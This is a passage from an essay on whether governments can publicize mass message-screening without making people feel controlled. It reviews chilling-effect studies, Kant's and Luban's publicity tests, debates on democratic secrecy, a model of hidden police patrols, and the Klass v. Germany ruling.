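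### Changed behaviour and felt control

Even if we knew exactly how many people stopped reading about car bombs, we wouldn't know how many felt controlled. If views fell by 10%, perhaps one reader in ten stayed away out of fear, or perhaps everyone read slightly less without thinking about it. Some people may also have calmly decided the article wasn't worth the risk.

People can also believe they are being monitored and not change what they do. Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, mentions a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed that the government monitored Muslims' internet use, but 89.1% said they had not changed their own behaviour. Some may have felt watched and carried on anyway. Others may have changed without noticing, or not wanted to admit it to a stranger. In a survey by the writers' organisation PEN, 28% of the American members who responded said they had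 censored themselves after the Snowden leaks, though writers who had done so were probably keener to reply.

Penney asked 415 internet users to rate how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew that the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This was higher than their ratings for privacy or for getting into trouble, but below the midpoint.

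These studies probably also overestimate the effect of publishing a screening act because the leaks exposed an official's false denial as well as the monitoring. In March 2013, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. When people learned in June that it did, some of their reaction may have been to the deception. A government could avoid that part of the reaction by publishing its act before turning the system on, but would risk provoking it later if it hid the system.

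### Being reminded

Marthews and Tucker, in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), discuss the common view that mass digital surveillance affects people less than older methods did. For example, a driver may panic at the sight of a police car by the road but hardly care about an NSA program. Marthews and Tucker think there is some truth in this view, because a police officer who openly watches you is showing an interest in you personally. A police car also reminds drivers of the police as they drive past.

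Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, tested reminders of government surveillance in an online survey. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, 255 people saw a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State group in Iraq, and some of them received a subtle reminder first. Stoycheff asked how willing they were to give their opinion and whether they thought other people agreed with them.

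After the reminder, people who considered surveillance justified spoke up more when they thought they were in the majority and less when they thought they were in the minority. Those who merely tolerated it did the same, though less strongly. This pattern, which communication researchers call a spiral of silence, did not appear among those who rejected surveillance.

This is a problem for premise (2), because the people who conformed most were the ones who approved of the monitoring, and they probably would not describe themselves as controlled. If the result is right, monitoring can narrow public debate without making people feel very controlled, and a designer who measured only that feeling would miss the damage. But the groups were small, since the 255 participants were divided by attitude and by whether they saw the reminder, and participants only said what they would post, which is easier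 than posting it.

Cameras remind people forcefully that they are being monitored. Plant and Ryan (1985), in *Intrinsic motivation and the effects of self‐consciousness, self‐awareness, and ego‐involvement*, found that video surveillance reduced people's intrinsic motivation, and that putting them in front of a mirror had a similar effect. A mirror doesn't monitor anyone, so some of the harm a camera does may come from making people self-conscious. Software that reads messages silently would avoid that part as long as nothing on the screen drew attention to it.

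### What the watcher wants

In *Surveillant Intentions and Intrinsic Motivation* (1993), Michael Enzle and Sharon Anderson kept the watching the same but varied why participants thought they were being watched. Participants who believed the watcher wanted to check whether they were following instructions, or to evaluate how well they did, later showed less interest in the activity. Those who thought the watcher was merely curious did not lose interest in the same way. Self-determination theory predicts this result. The activity was brief and little was at stake, so the experiment is better evidence that purpose matters than of how much it would matter to someone whose government reads their messages.

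Screening software might seem less oppressive than an analyst, because software doesn't gossip or form a low opinion of anyone. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek found the opposite in *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (2024). They ran four experiments:

- 107 people recalled times when a person or an algorithm had monitored them.
- 157 people, and then another 117, came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm supposedly evaluated them.
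- 814 people imagined working in a call centre under one kind of monitoring or the other.

People under algorithmic monitoring felt they had less autonomy in three of the four experiments. They also criticised the monitoring more in the first three experiments and performed worse in both experiments with a real task. In the call-centre experiment, saying that the algorithm would be used to help workers develop, not to grade them, reduced both the loss of autonomy and the intention to resist.

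These experiments measured something close to felt control, which makes them more relevant to premise (2) than page-view counts. But they compared two kinds of monitoring that people knew about, so they don't show how much worse either was than no monitoring. The monitors were also judging how well people worked, whereas the screening software looks for one rare crime and doesn't evaluate the gardener's writing. People might mind it less for that reason, or they might mind it more because their messages are private.

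More recent work suggests that people adjust their behavior to how they think an AI system will assess them. In *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (2025), Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse report 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought that an AI system would assess them, for instance for a job, presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor, because they believed that AI gives more weight to analytical traits. Job applicants try to impress any assessor, so this need not involve feeling controlled. But people who knew that software was screening their messages might similarly try to guess what it would flag, and might drop harmless jokes about bombs that it would not have flagged.

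### Learning what a system is used for

China's social credit systems collect records about people and businesses and reward or punish them accordingly. Surveys in China have found considerable support for the systems, though critics regard them as tools of repression. Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao investigated the reasons for this support in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022). In their study of 750 college students in three regions, telling some students how the authorities could use the systems for repression significantly reduced support, while telling others that the systems helped to maintain social order did not increase it. In a separate survey of 2,028 internet users across the country, support was higher among people who had heard about the systems through state media.

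The experiment measured support, but people can oppose a system without feeling controlled by it. Students may also differ from older people, and anyone in China may hesitate to criticise the government in a survey. Still, the students who learned about repression reacted to what the authorities might do with the social credit system, not merely to its existence. That combines a hostile purpose with possible consequences for the students themselves.

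A government could cynically conclude from this that it can keep public support by publishing the system and describing only its good uses, but an account that left out repression would not achieve publicity. If a full account makes people feel threatened because the system really can be used against them, their feeling is warranted, in Laborde's sense, and the way to reduce it is to remove the repressive powers.

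### Monitoring at work

Rudolf Siegel and colleagues published a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring of employees in 2022, based on 70 independent samples. They found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress, and almost none with performance.

These effects are small. If half the workers in a large group were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. So most of the difference in stress between workers comes from other things.

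In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2022), Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples, with about 23,000 people in total, to study whether the way employers monitor workers matters. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. But monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, and they found no evidence that it improved performance.

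This evidence gives some support to both sides of the argument about publicity. Employers who explain their monitoring are better liked than those who leave workers guessing, which is evidence against the idea that more knowledge always makes people feel more controlled. Germany's Constitutional Court has argued that not knowing can itself cause that feeling. But transparency did not eliminate the stress, and the comparison was between clear and unclear monitoring, so it did not cover monitoring that workers had never heard of. Employers who explain their monitoring openly may also be better employers in other ways.

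An employee can usually change jobs, but the gardener would have to leave the country to escape a national screening act. On the other hand, the employee's boss watches ordinary work all day and may cut their pay because of it, whereas the screening software would ignore nearly everything the gardener did.

### Expecting something to happen

In an experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, 768 employees of an American telemarketing company phoned people to ask for donations. Daniel Nagin and colleagues varied how many false reports of promised donations the managers appeared to catch. A significant fraction of the employees cheated more when they seemed less likely to be caught, but many others didn't change their behavior. Those who cheated more tended to think the company treated its staff badly. The effect of expected consequences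 therefore depended partly on trust.

Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked about 1,200 American internet users how they would respond to several hypothetical situations. Government surveillance and legal notices addressed to them personally had the largest chilling effects, and younger people and women were more likely to be deterred. As in the Stoycheff experiment, people were predicting their own behaviour, and a question about surveillance makes people think about something they might otherwise rarely consider.

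A personal notice is an extreme case of the fourth variable, since it leaves no doubt that someone has singled you out. A published screening act would be at the other extreme for almost everybody. If the software wrongly flags one person in 100,000 each year, the gardener would have about a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged over 50 years. Publishing that rate might reassure people who had imagined something much worse.

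However, averages can mislead when false alerts fall disproportionately on one group. Suppose that a religious minority makes up 1% of a country of 50 million but accounts for half of the 500 false alerts each year. Each member's annual risk of a false alert is then 1 in 2,000, about 100 times that of everyone else. Members would have reason to feel targeted even if surveys found that most people in the country were relaxed about monitoring, and the survey of Muslim Americans suggests that some might hide this feeling by carrying on as before.

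### Whether the feeling fades

Sören Preibusch, whose work Penney reviews, studied searches on Bing and the use of the privacy browser Tor from May 2013 to January 2014. He found that people changed their behaviour immediately after the Snowden leaks, but that the changes "faded quickly". Penney, by contrast, found a downward trend that lasted for more than a year. That trend may largely reflect the move to phones, so Preibusch's result seems more reliable, although Bing's users may not be typical.

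A return to old habits could mean that people no longer minded being monitored, were tired of being careful, or thought caution was pointless. Web traffic data can't distinguish between these explanations.

For *Long-Term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012), Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras and microphones into ten volunteer households in Finland for six months, and recorded what the residents did on their computers and phones. Most people became more used to the surveillance, partly by learning to do private things where the equipment couldn't record them. Someone who has moved every difficult conversation to a café may honestly say that the cameras at home no longer bother them. The volunteers were also presumably less bothered by cameras than most people to begin with.

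Monitoring may also affect people who say it doesn't concern them. In *Big Brother* (2024), Kiley Seymour and colleagues tested how quickly 54 people became aware of faces hidden by a visual trick. Participants who knew that cameras were monitoring them noticed the faces faster, although they reported little concern about the cameras. This effect isn't very harmful, but it shows that asking people whether they feel watched can miss some of the effects of monitoring.

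So habit probably weakens the feeling of being controlled, though some of the apparent weakening comes from people avoiding the monitoring. The gardener can avoid a camera in the kitchen by stepping outside, but has no easy way to avoid software that reads every message and purchase. Getting used to such software might therefore be more genuine habituation or something closer to resignation.

### Whether a forgotten system is still public

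Suppose that ten years after parliament passes the screening act, the gardener never thinks about it. If someone asks whether the government screens messages, the gardener says, "Oh yes, I think there was a law about that," and could find the text in a minute. The gardener still knows about the screening in the ordinary sense, just as people know their mother's birthday while they are asleep. Publicity requires only that people can know a rule, not that they keep it in mind.

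If the gardener has forgotten completely and would say that nobody screens messages, the gardener no longer knows about the system but *can* know, as long as the act is easy to find and nobody discourages people from looking. A child born after newspapers stopped covering the system is in the same position, so the government would have to keep the information where newcomers would come across it, such as in a school lesson or an annual report.

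Forgetting is a bigger threat to mutual knowledge. If everyone remembers the act but nobody mentions it, each person may conclude that the others have forgotten it or don't care, which would make it harder for campaigners to organise against a bad change.

People's memory of the act may also be out of date. If parliament later allows the software to look for tax fraud, people who remember only the original act will have a false belief about how the government enforces its laws, and their calm will depend on that belief. Because knowing about the original act doesn't count as knowing about the new version, the government would need to announce the change as clearly as it announced the original, and accept that the announcement will remind people of the system and make some feel watched again.

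Designers therefore have a reason to be selective about reminders. A warning above every message would constantly remind people of the monitoring without telling them anything new. Announcing rule changes and reporting the number of false alerts each year would give people what they need to judge the system without interrupting every conversation.

### The premise that survives

The evidence is too mixed for premise (2) as it stands, but it also counts against the opposite claim that monitoring does nothing if people know about it and behave well. A version that fits better is:

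Some people feel controlled when they know they are being monitored. They are more likely to feel this way when they are reminded of the monitoring, think its purpose is hostile, or expect it to have consequences for them.

No single study supports all of (2a). The experiments by Enzle and Anderson and by Schlund and Zitek are good evidence for the part about purpose. The evidence for the parts about reminders and consequences comes more from small experiments and imagined situations. No one in these experiments was told that software was reading all their private messages and would show one to a human only if it found a match, so applying (2a) to the screening system involves some guesswork.

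If (2a) replaces (2), the original argument still works against anyone who insists that a design must not make anyone feel controlled. But it no longer works if a design can succeed while imposing some felt control, as (3a) allows.

The surviving premise also implies that the government can make fewer people feel controlled without hiding anything, since it can tell people how it monitors them without constantly reminding them, having a hostile purpose or producing frequent false alerts. If the purpose is hostile or false alerts are frequent, an honest account will make more people feel controlled, and they will be right to object.

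## What may stay secret while the rule is public

One way to avoid the original argument's conclusion was to weaken premise (1) and let some details of enforcement stay secret. This helps only if the details people are entitled to know are mostly different from the details that make them feel controlled.

### What a government could disclose

The table lists seven things a government could disclose about the screening system. The last column is partly guesswork because it applies (2a), which links felt control to reminders, hostile purposes and expected consequences.

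| Detail | In the screening system | Does the government owe it to the public? | Likely effect on felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| That monitoring exists | Software reads everyone's messages and purchases | Yes | Some, mostly while the news is fresh |
| The rule | Nobody may plan a mass killing | Yes | Little, unless the rule is vague |
| The method | An analyst sees only the matches | In outline | Depends on how intrusive it is |
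| The odds of detection | How many plots the software would find | Roughly | Little for people with nothing to hide |
| The time and place | Which messages the software is reading now | No | Strong near a visible monitor, weaker but wider if people have to guess |
| The person targeted | An analyst has opened the gardener's file | Not during an investigation | Very strong |
| The results | Yearly numbers of alerts, arrests and mistakes | Yes | Reassuring or alarming, depending on the numbers |

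Most of the information a government owes the public is general, such as a law or an annual count, while the strongest feelings come from particulars, such as an officer at the door. So a government can often meet its duty without causing much of that feeling. But some people will mind that the system exists at all, and partial secrecy can't spare them that. Hiding when and where the government monitors people can also make more of them feel watched, because nobody can rule out being watched at any given moment.

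The third column also needs a defence. A minister could claim that the system's existence is itself an operational detail, and that revealing it would help killers.

### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret plans in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity" (as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A maxim is the principle someone acts on. To apply the test, you imagine announcing your maxim and ask whether you could still achieve your purpose. Kant thought that if the announcement would turn everyone against you, it could only be because your maxim threatened them with injustice.

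One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour whose land cuts its territory in two. If the large state announced this policy, small states would unite against it in time, or rival powers would compete for the same land. Kant concludes that the policy is unjust. The test only requires imagining the announcement, so it might still allow some actual secrecy.

Passing the test does not make a maxim right. Kant says that a ruler with irresistible power can openly announce that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion, because announcing it does him no harm. According to the encyclopedia, this means that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims will pass. If nobody could avoid the screening software, a government could announce that it was screening for criticism of the president and continue without difficulty.

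Kant also suggested a positive principle, that maxims agree with justice if they *need* publicity to succeed. Rawls's public penalties fit this principle well. But an occupying army's threat to shoot ten villagers for every dead soldier is unjust, even though it also works only if the villagers hear about it.

The test can also condemn plans that seem perfectly just. Suppose the police plan to raid a mafia warehouse at dawn on 4 June. If they announced this, the mafiosi would leave beforehand, so the plan fails the test.

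### How generally to describe a plan

The police could also describe the same raid with a more general maxim, "we search criminals' premises without warning when a law allows it". They can publish that maxim without spoiling the raid, because it doesn't tell the mafiosi when to leave. So whether the raid passes Kant's test depends on how generally the police describe it, and Kant does not say which description to use.

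Officials who can choose how to describe a policy can make almost any policy pass the publicity test. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary country whose courts aim at peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people accept rulings more readily when they think them just. This would stop working if the courts announced it. But according to the encyclopedia, they could safely announce a vaguer principle, that institutions may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another when this best serves the real goal. A minister who denied that the screening system existed could defend the lie with much the same principle.

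Sometimes, however, a general description is the right one. A Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that a document exists, would be useless if the agency had to explain each refusal. But the agency can still publish its rule for refusing, which is to give no answer when even a yes or no would reveal what it is entitled to protect. According to the encyclopedia, this is acceptable if the public can discuss what counts as a legitimate ground for secrecy and procedures exist for checking its use. Under this rule, people also know that they are not being told something, whereas the courts' policy leaves them with a false belief about what the courts are for.

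### Luban's repair

The legal philosopher David Luban, who wrote *The Publicity Principle* (1996), offers a repair that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers sound. In his version, the fact that a maxim would fail if announced is a sign of injustice only if it would fail at least partly because people had morally good reasons to resist.

The repair gives the right answers in the cases so far. The mafiosi would leave the warehouse to stay out of prison, which is no evidence against the raid. The small states would unite to keep their independence, which is a good reason, so Kant's verdict on the large state stands. The repair also handles the encyclopedia's example of freedom-of-information laws, which may work best if campaigners know them well and civil servants seldom think about them, because officials who expect requests for documents may stop writing things down. Those officials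 would be trying to hide their mistakes, so their reaction doesn't show that it is unjust not to remind them of the laws.

If a government announced the screening system, someone planning a massacre would pay in cash and write in code, but that would not show whether the system is just. Other people would sue the government, vote against it or move their private conversations to a service the software can't read, and many of them would have good reasons. If the minister keeps the order secret even partly because voters might repeal it, the order fails Luban's version of the test.

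The repair also suggests an answer to the problem of wording, although this goes beyond Luban's suggestion. A description should include everything that would give people a good reason to resist. "We prevent serious crime by lawful means" omits what most objectors would object to, that software reads everyone's messages. "We scan everyone's messages for signs of a planned mass killing, and keep the trigger phrases secret" discloses the scanning and omits only the phrases themselves, which would help the killer.

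Kant compared his principle to an axiom and thought it easy to apply, but Luban's version works only for someone who already knows which reasons for resisting are good. It is also still a thought experiment that the minister can carry out alone, and a minister who likes the system will probably imagine a public that likes it too.

### Being open about keeping secrets

An actual public can disagree with the minister, so the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), asked officials to be open about keeping secrets. As Mokrosinska (2018) explains in *Why states have no right to privacy*, Thompson argues that secret policies cause two problems in a democracy, since people can neither authorise what they don't know about nor hold officials to account for it. He thinks officials can at least partly solve both problems if they admit that they are keeping something secret,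 give their reasons in general terms, and explain how they decide what to keep secret. He calls this second-order publicity.

A screening act that followed his advice could state that the trigger phrases are secret because killers could otherwise avoid them. It could also name the committee that approves the phrases and require a review by that committee every two years of whether they still need to be secret. The gardener could then object to the secrecy or to the committee without seeing a trigger phrase.

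Mokrosinska argues that second-order publicity is unnecessary for the first problem and inadequate for the second. The argument about authorisation runs:

1. A democratic decision binds people because of how it came about, whatever it says, provided that it stays within certain limits.
2. So people can authorise decisions without judging what each one says.
3. If they needn't judge what a decision says, they needn't know what it says.

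So people can authorise secret policies, and their ignorance is not a defect that openness about secrecy has to make up for.

Philosophers call the feature in step (1) content-independence. For example, a driver who thinks that a limit of 30 should be 40 still has to drive at 30. But this driver knows what the limit is and can campaign to raise it, so the example doesn't support step (3). The fact that a decision binds people who disagree with it doesn't show that it binds people who have had no chance to disagree. Also, nobody can tell whether a decision stays within the limits in step (1) without knowing something about its content. Mokrosinska accepts that someone must check this, but treats it as a question of accountability.

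Mokrosinska and Thompson disagree less in practice than they seem to. Mokrosinska's *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that citizens need to know and authorise the rules under which officials make policies, but don't need to know the details of those policies. A public law that sets out when and how officials may keep secrets would give citizens much of that knowledge, and it is also most of what Thompson asks for.

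### Shallow and deep secrets

A secret is shallow if people know that something is being kept from them, and deep if they don't. The philosopher Mokrosinska thinks that democracies have a right to keep secrets, but defends only shallow ones. When a government marks a programme as classified, it tells people not to look for the details, and nobody can follow an instruction they don't know about. People also can't demand an account of a programme they don't know exists. So Mokrosinska would say that undisclosed screening lacks democratic authority.

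Here too, whether people know that a programme exists depends on how we describe it. In Mokrosinska's example of a shallow secret, people know that the intelligence services collect information on terrorist suspects but don't know what the programmes involve. Before June 2013, Americans knew that the NSA collected intelligence in secret, but many didn't realise that it was collecting records of their own phone calls. The programme was a shallow secret if we describe it as secret intelligence work, but a deep one if we describe it as the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

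As suggested for Kant's test, an official's admission should be specific enough to include whatever people would have good reason to object to. "The security service uses secret methods against mass killers" would be too vague, since the gardener would probably think of informers and watch lists. The government would have to say that the system reads everyone's messages.

### Checking a policy by its results

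Mokrosinska's other objection is harder to answer. Second-order publicity lets people judge a secret programme only as a general policy, but the controversial part may be how officials apply it. Thompson concedes this. Suppose the screening act requires analysts to look for "signs of a planned mass killing", and secret guidance lists regular attendance at a certain mosque as one. Most people might approve of the act, but nobody outside the office would know about the guidance.

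One remedy is to let a few outsiders see the secrets. Stirnimann, in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, argues that every decision to conceal something should be accountable to someone unaffiliated with the authority that made it. Parliamentary committees often fill this role, but they usually depend on the agencies they oversee for information. Mokrosinska collects several proposals for strengthening them. One is to give opposition parties seats, as in Germany, where the majority and the minority take turns chairing the committee. Others are to give committees the power to demand documents and to keep their membership small enough that agencies can't plausibly refuse for fear of leaks.

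Such a committee may act too late if nobody tells it that the police have bought a new tool. *Visible Policing* describes how American police often adopt tools such as facial recognition without robust oversight or public awareness, and argues that this relative secrecy makes it harder for legislatures, regulators and courts to restrain the police. This is a reason to publish at least an outline of the method, even if the public would read only the headline.

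Published results let everyone else check how the rule is enforced. If the annual report shows that half of the false alerts fall on a small religious minority, readers can see that something is wrong without seeing the guidance that caused it.

Governments don't always want to release such figures. A human rights group in Belgrade asked Serbia's intelligence agency how many people it had put under electronic surveillance in 2005, and the agency refused to say. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the group in 2013. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* points out that the court relied on an earlier order from Serbia's own information commissioner telling the agency to answer. Mokrosinska takes this as support for the view that there is a general human right to know, but that each country's laws settle what it covers, and so what may stay secret. A parliament could then define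 the right so narrowly that it covered nothing embarrassing. Mokrosinska's rejection of deep secrets partly limits this danger, because a parliament could withhold figures about the screening system but not conceal its existence.

Officials who can choose which results to publish will tend to choose flattering ones. The introduction to Bruno's dissertation, *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (2017), describes a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the FBI in September 2016, just after it had published files from its investigation of Hillary Clinton "in the interest of transparency". Warren asked why the same principle didn't apply to its files on the bankers whom it had not recommended prosecuting after the 2008 financial crisis. Bruno thinks the FBI's appeal to transparency could not explain why it treated the two sets of files differently. The operators of a screening system could likewise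 publicise every massacre they stopped and say nothing about the people they wrongly flagged. A law passed before the system started could prevent this by listing the figures they must publish every year, whatever those turn out to be.

### Where to hide the patrols

Hiding the time and place of enforcement needs a different kind of justification, since the main reason to do it is that it works better. Whether it works better depends on whom the authorities are trying to deter. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding as a metaphor for school exams, where teachers must decide how much to tell students about what the test will cover.

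Suppose the police can patrol two of ten equally busy roads, a speeding driver who meets a patrol pays a fine of 100, and drivers can't switch roads. Drivers speed if speeding is worth more to them than the expected fine. If the police publish the odds but hide the locations, the chance of meeting a patrol is 2 in 10 on every road, so the expected fine is 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the police announce the locations, the expected fine is 100 on two of the roads and nothing on the other eight. The table shows how many roads the patrols deter speeding on.

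| What drivers know | If speeding is worth 15 | If speeding is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The odds but not the locations | 10 | 0 |
| The locations | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing about the patrols | 0 | 0 |

More generally, with *k* patrols on *n* roads and a fine of *F*, hidden patrols deter speeding on every road if it is worth less than *kF*/*n* to drivers, and on no road otherwise. Announced patrols deter speeding on the *k* patrolled roads if it is worth less than *F*. If some drivers on each road value speeding at 15 and the rest at 30, hiding the patrols' locations prevents more speeding than announcing them when the first group makes up more than a fifth of all drivers.

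Lazear reaches a similar conclusion about schools. Students who find learning hard are like the drivers who value speeding at 30, because a small chance that a topic will be tested isn't enough to make them study it. The school should announce exactly what the test requires for these students.

The police can also announce part of the information. Suppose they have only one patrol and speeding is worth 15. If they spread it over all ten roads, the expected fine is 10 and everyone speeds. If they announce the exact road, they deter speeding only there. But if they announce that the patrol is on one of six named roads, the expected fine on those six is about 16.7, and nobody speeds on any of them. They could choose a different six each week. A police crackdown, which is a temporary burst of intense policing, works in a similar way. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico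 and Todd (2010) show that random crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for several police aims, and find support for their theory in Belgian police data on traffic.

Patrols that nobody has heard of will fine some speeders on two roads, but they won't change how anyone drives until drivers hear about them. Police who want to prevent speeding therefore have their own reason to publicise the patrols, and usually the odds as well. If the odds are higher than drivers expect, publishing them deters more people, so drivers who think about it may take silence as a sign that the odds are low.

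Hiding the locations has a drawback that the table doesn't show. Suppose each road has 100 drivers, and one in ten of those who think a patrol may be nearby feels watched. Then 20 people feel watched if the locations are announced and 100 if they are hidden, including people who have never driven too fast. The feeling may be stronger on the two announced roads, because seeing a patrol probably reminds drivers of the police more forcefully than having to guess where one is. Under (3a), which allows some felt control if it is worth bearing, hiding the locations is acceptable only if having eight more roads free of speeding justifies making 80 more people uneasy. It may well do so if the roads are dangerous.

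The example does not fully apply to mass killing. If the government announced that it screened only two of ten messaging services, a would-be killer could switch services and would use one of the other eight. Someone who expects to die in the attack may not fear punishment. The chance of detection would then not deter them, and the system would have to find the plot.

Hidden timing could still help it do that. The software could read a random fifth of all messages, and the government could publish that fraction. If a plot takes ten incriminating messages, the software would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of reading at least one. It would leave about four out of five of the gardener's messages unread, but the gardener wouldn't know which ones and might feel watched while writing all of them. Sampling might therefore reduce the amount of reading more than it reduces the feeling of being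 watched.

### Whether the police may refuse to answer

Suppose the gardener writes to the police to ask whether an analyst is reading their file. If the police truthfully say no to everyone they aren't investigating, anyone who is refused an answer can infer that they are under investigation. To keep investigations secret, the police have to give everyone the same non-answer.

Gary Marx's *When Doing Wrong Means Doing Right* gives the example of a journalist who asks whether a pawn shop is a front for a police sting. Marx thinks a press officer may say "no comment" and may also try to persuade the newspaper to hold the story for a while. He adds that it would be unrealistic and harmful to forbid all police deception of the press during an investigation. Deceiving a journalist goes further than saying "no comment", which at least lets the journalist know that the question is still open.

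It is much easier for the police to defend refusing to say whether they are investigating someone than refusing to say whether the screening system exists. The gardener can accept the first refusal, knowing that there is a system and that the law limits it. If the police also refuse to answer the second question, the gardener doesn't know whether there is anything to object to. Officials sometimes defend wider refusals by arguing that criminals can piece together a complete picture from details that are harmless on their own. This can happen, but almost any fact could be one of those details, so the argument would justify keeping everything secret. Officials who rely on it should have to explain to someone independent what the fact they want to withhold would add to the picture.

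Even when there is good reason to keep monitoring secret, a wrongly flagged person can't complain, because they don't know they have anything to complain about. Many legal systems try to make up for this by having a judge approve the monitoring beforehand or by telling the person afterwards.

### Agreeing not to know

People sometimes want things kept secret from them. Mokrosinska imagines someone who loves surprises and asks a friend, Smith, to keep the plans for a birthday party secret. Normally Smith could hide a letter and the other person could try to find it. After the request, Smith has a right to keep the letter hidden, and the other person has a duty not to read it.

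Some employers make a similar arrangement for phishing tests, in which they send staff fake versions of the emails criminals use to steal passwords. A test with an announced date would show only that people can be careful for a day, so the employer asks staff at the start of the year to agree that it may send fake emails without warning.

Whether the staff have really consented depends partly on what they knew when they agreed. They need to know what sort of test it is, what the employer will record and what will happen to people who click, but not the dates or the wording. Someone who agreed to fake parcel notices has not agreed to a fake message saying their daughter is in hospital. Consent to tests described as training also doesn't cover using the results to choose whom to dismiss.

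Employees must also have been able to refuse the tests. A new recruit who has already left another job when they find the clause about tests on page 40 of the contract hardly has a choice. It helps if employees can withdraw later without being punished, and if the employer tells them about each test afterwards, so that they can decide whether to keep agreeing.

Staff who consent to unannounced email tests may still feel watched, because any email could be a test, just as any road could have a hidden patrol. But if they agreed because they understood the danger, they may see the tests as useful information about their own habits. According to self-determination theory, that should be easier to live with than pressure from management.

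The screening act hides much the same things as the phishing test, but the gardener never agreed to it. The government couldn't let people opt out either, because those planning a massacre would be among the first to do so. A vote in parliament may bind the people who opposed the act, but it doesn't mean they consented. Mokrosinska therefore bases the state's right to secrecy on democratic authority, and uses the birthday party to show that a right to keep a secret can come from the relationship between two parties. At a birthday party, the person can change that relationship more easily, by saying, "I've changed my mind, tell me now." Citizens can come closest to this by repealing the law that allows the secrecy, which they can do only if the law is public.

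## How courts treat secret surveillance and later notice

Since the 1970s, European courts have usually required lawmakers to publish the law that allows surveillance, but let officials use it on a particular person without telling them. When officials do this, someone independent must check them, and they must often also give the person later notice, after the surveillance has ended.

### Five lawyers whom nobody had watched

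West Germany's G 10 Act of 1968, named after the article of the constitution that protects private communication, let the authorities open letters and record phone calls to protect national security. The act barred officials from telling people that they had been watched and barred those people from challenging the surveillance in court. Five lawyers, including a judge and a senior prosecutor, accepted that the state needed such powers but objected to these two rules.

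None of the five applicants knew whether anyone had ever watched them. Only people who claim to be victims of a violation can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, so a government could have blocked every complaint by keeping its targets unaware of the surveillance. In *Case of Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the court called this unacceptable. It held that the mere existence of the act involved a "menace of surveillance", which interfered with the right of everyone who used the post or the telephone to respect for their private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the convention.

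At the hearing, a government representative said that the authorities had never watched any of the five, even by mistake. The court said that this did not affect their right to complain. Its reasoning resembles Pettit's example of the doorkeeper who could shut any door at will, since officials had power over everyone's letters whether or not they opened any. Pettit would call this domination, though the court called it interference. The finding also covered people who had never heard of the act, so the court did not need evidence that anyone had felt watched.

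### Secrecy with safeguards

A government can justify interfering with private correspondence if it acts under a law and the interference is necessary in a democratic society, for instance to protect national security. The court decided unanimously that the G 10 Act met this standard, because it limited the officials in several ways:

- They needed factual indications that someone was planning, committing or had committed certain serious crimes, and other methods had to be hopeless or considerably harder.
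- A minister had to order each measure, which lapsed after three months unless the minister renewed it.
- An official with a judge's qualifications looked at the material first and destroyed anything irrelevant.
- A board of five members of parliament, including the opposition, and an independent commission of three people supervised the minister.

The court thought it desirable in principle for a judge to supervise surveillance, but accepted the board and the commission as a substitute. Judge Pinheiro Farinha agreed with the result but not with this part of the reasoning. He thought the separation of powers required an independent judge to order surveillance, and found it hard to accept that a politician could decide alone whether there were grounds for suspicion.

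The ban on telling people they had been under surveillance had already ended by then. In 1970, Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled that officials must inform a target as soon as they can without endangering the purpose of the surveillance. Once informed, the target could ask a court to declare the surveillance unlawful, claim damages or have documents destroyed.

The European court declined to require notice in every case. A threat can last for decades after officials stop watching a particular person, and a letter to that person might reveal how the intelligence services work or who their agents are. Those are good reasons for exceptions. The court added a weaker one, that when surveillance is justified, staying silent afterwards cannot violate the convention because the silence makes the surveillance effective. By that reasoning, a government could also hide the act authorizing the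 surveillance whenever hiding it made the surveillance more effective. The court avoids this conclusion by separately requiring a law and "adequate and effective guarantees against abuse".

The case gives only limited support to the minister who wants to screen everyone's messages, because the G 10 Act didn't allow general or exploratory surveillance, and the court mentioned this in the act's favour.

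### The German ruling on data retention

From 2008, a German law that implemented a European Union directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of nearly all communications for six months. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said or which websites they had visited. The police and intelligence services could ask for these records. About 34,000 people joined one of the complaints against the law.

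In *BVerfGE 125, 260* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void because it was too weak on data security, on what the authorities could use the records for, on openness and on legal protection. The court did not object to six months of storage as such.

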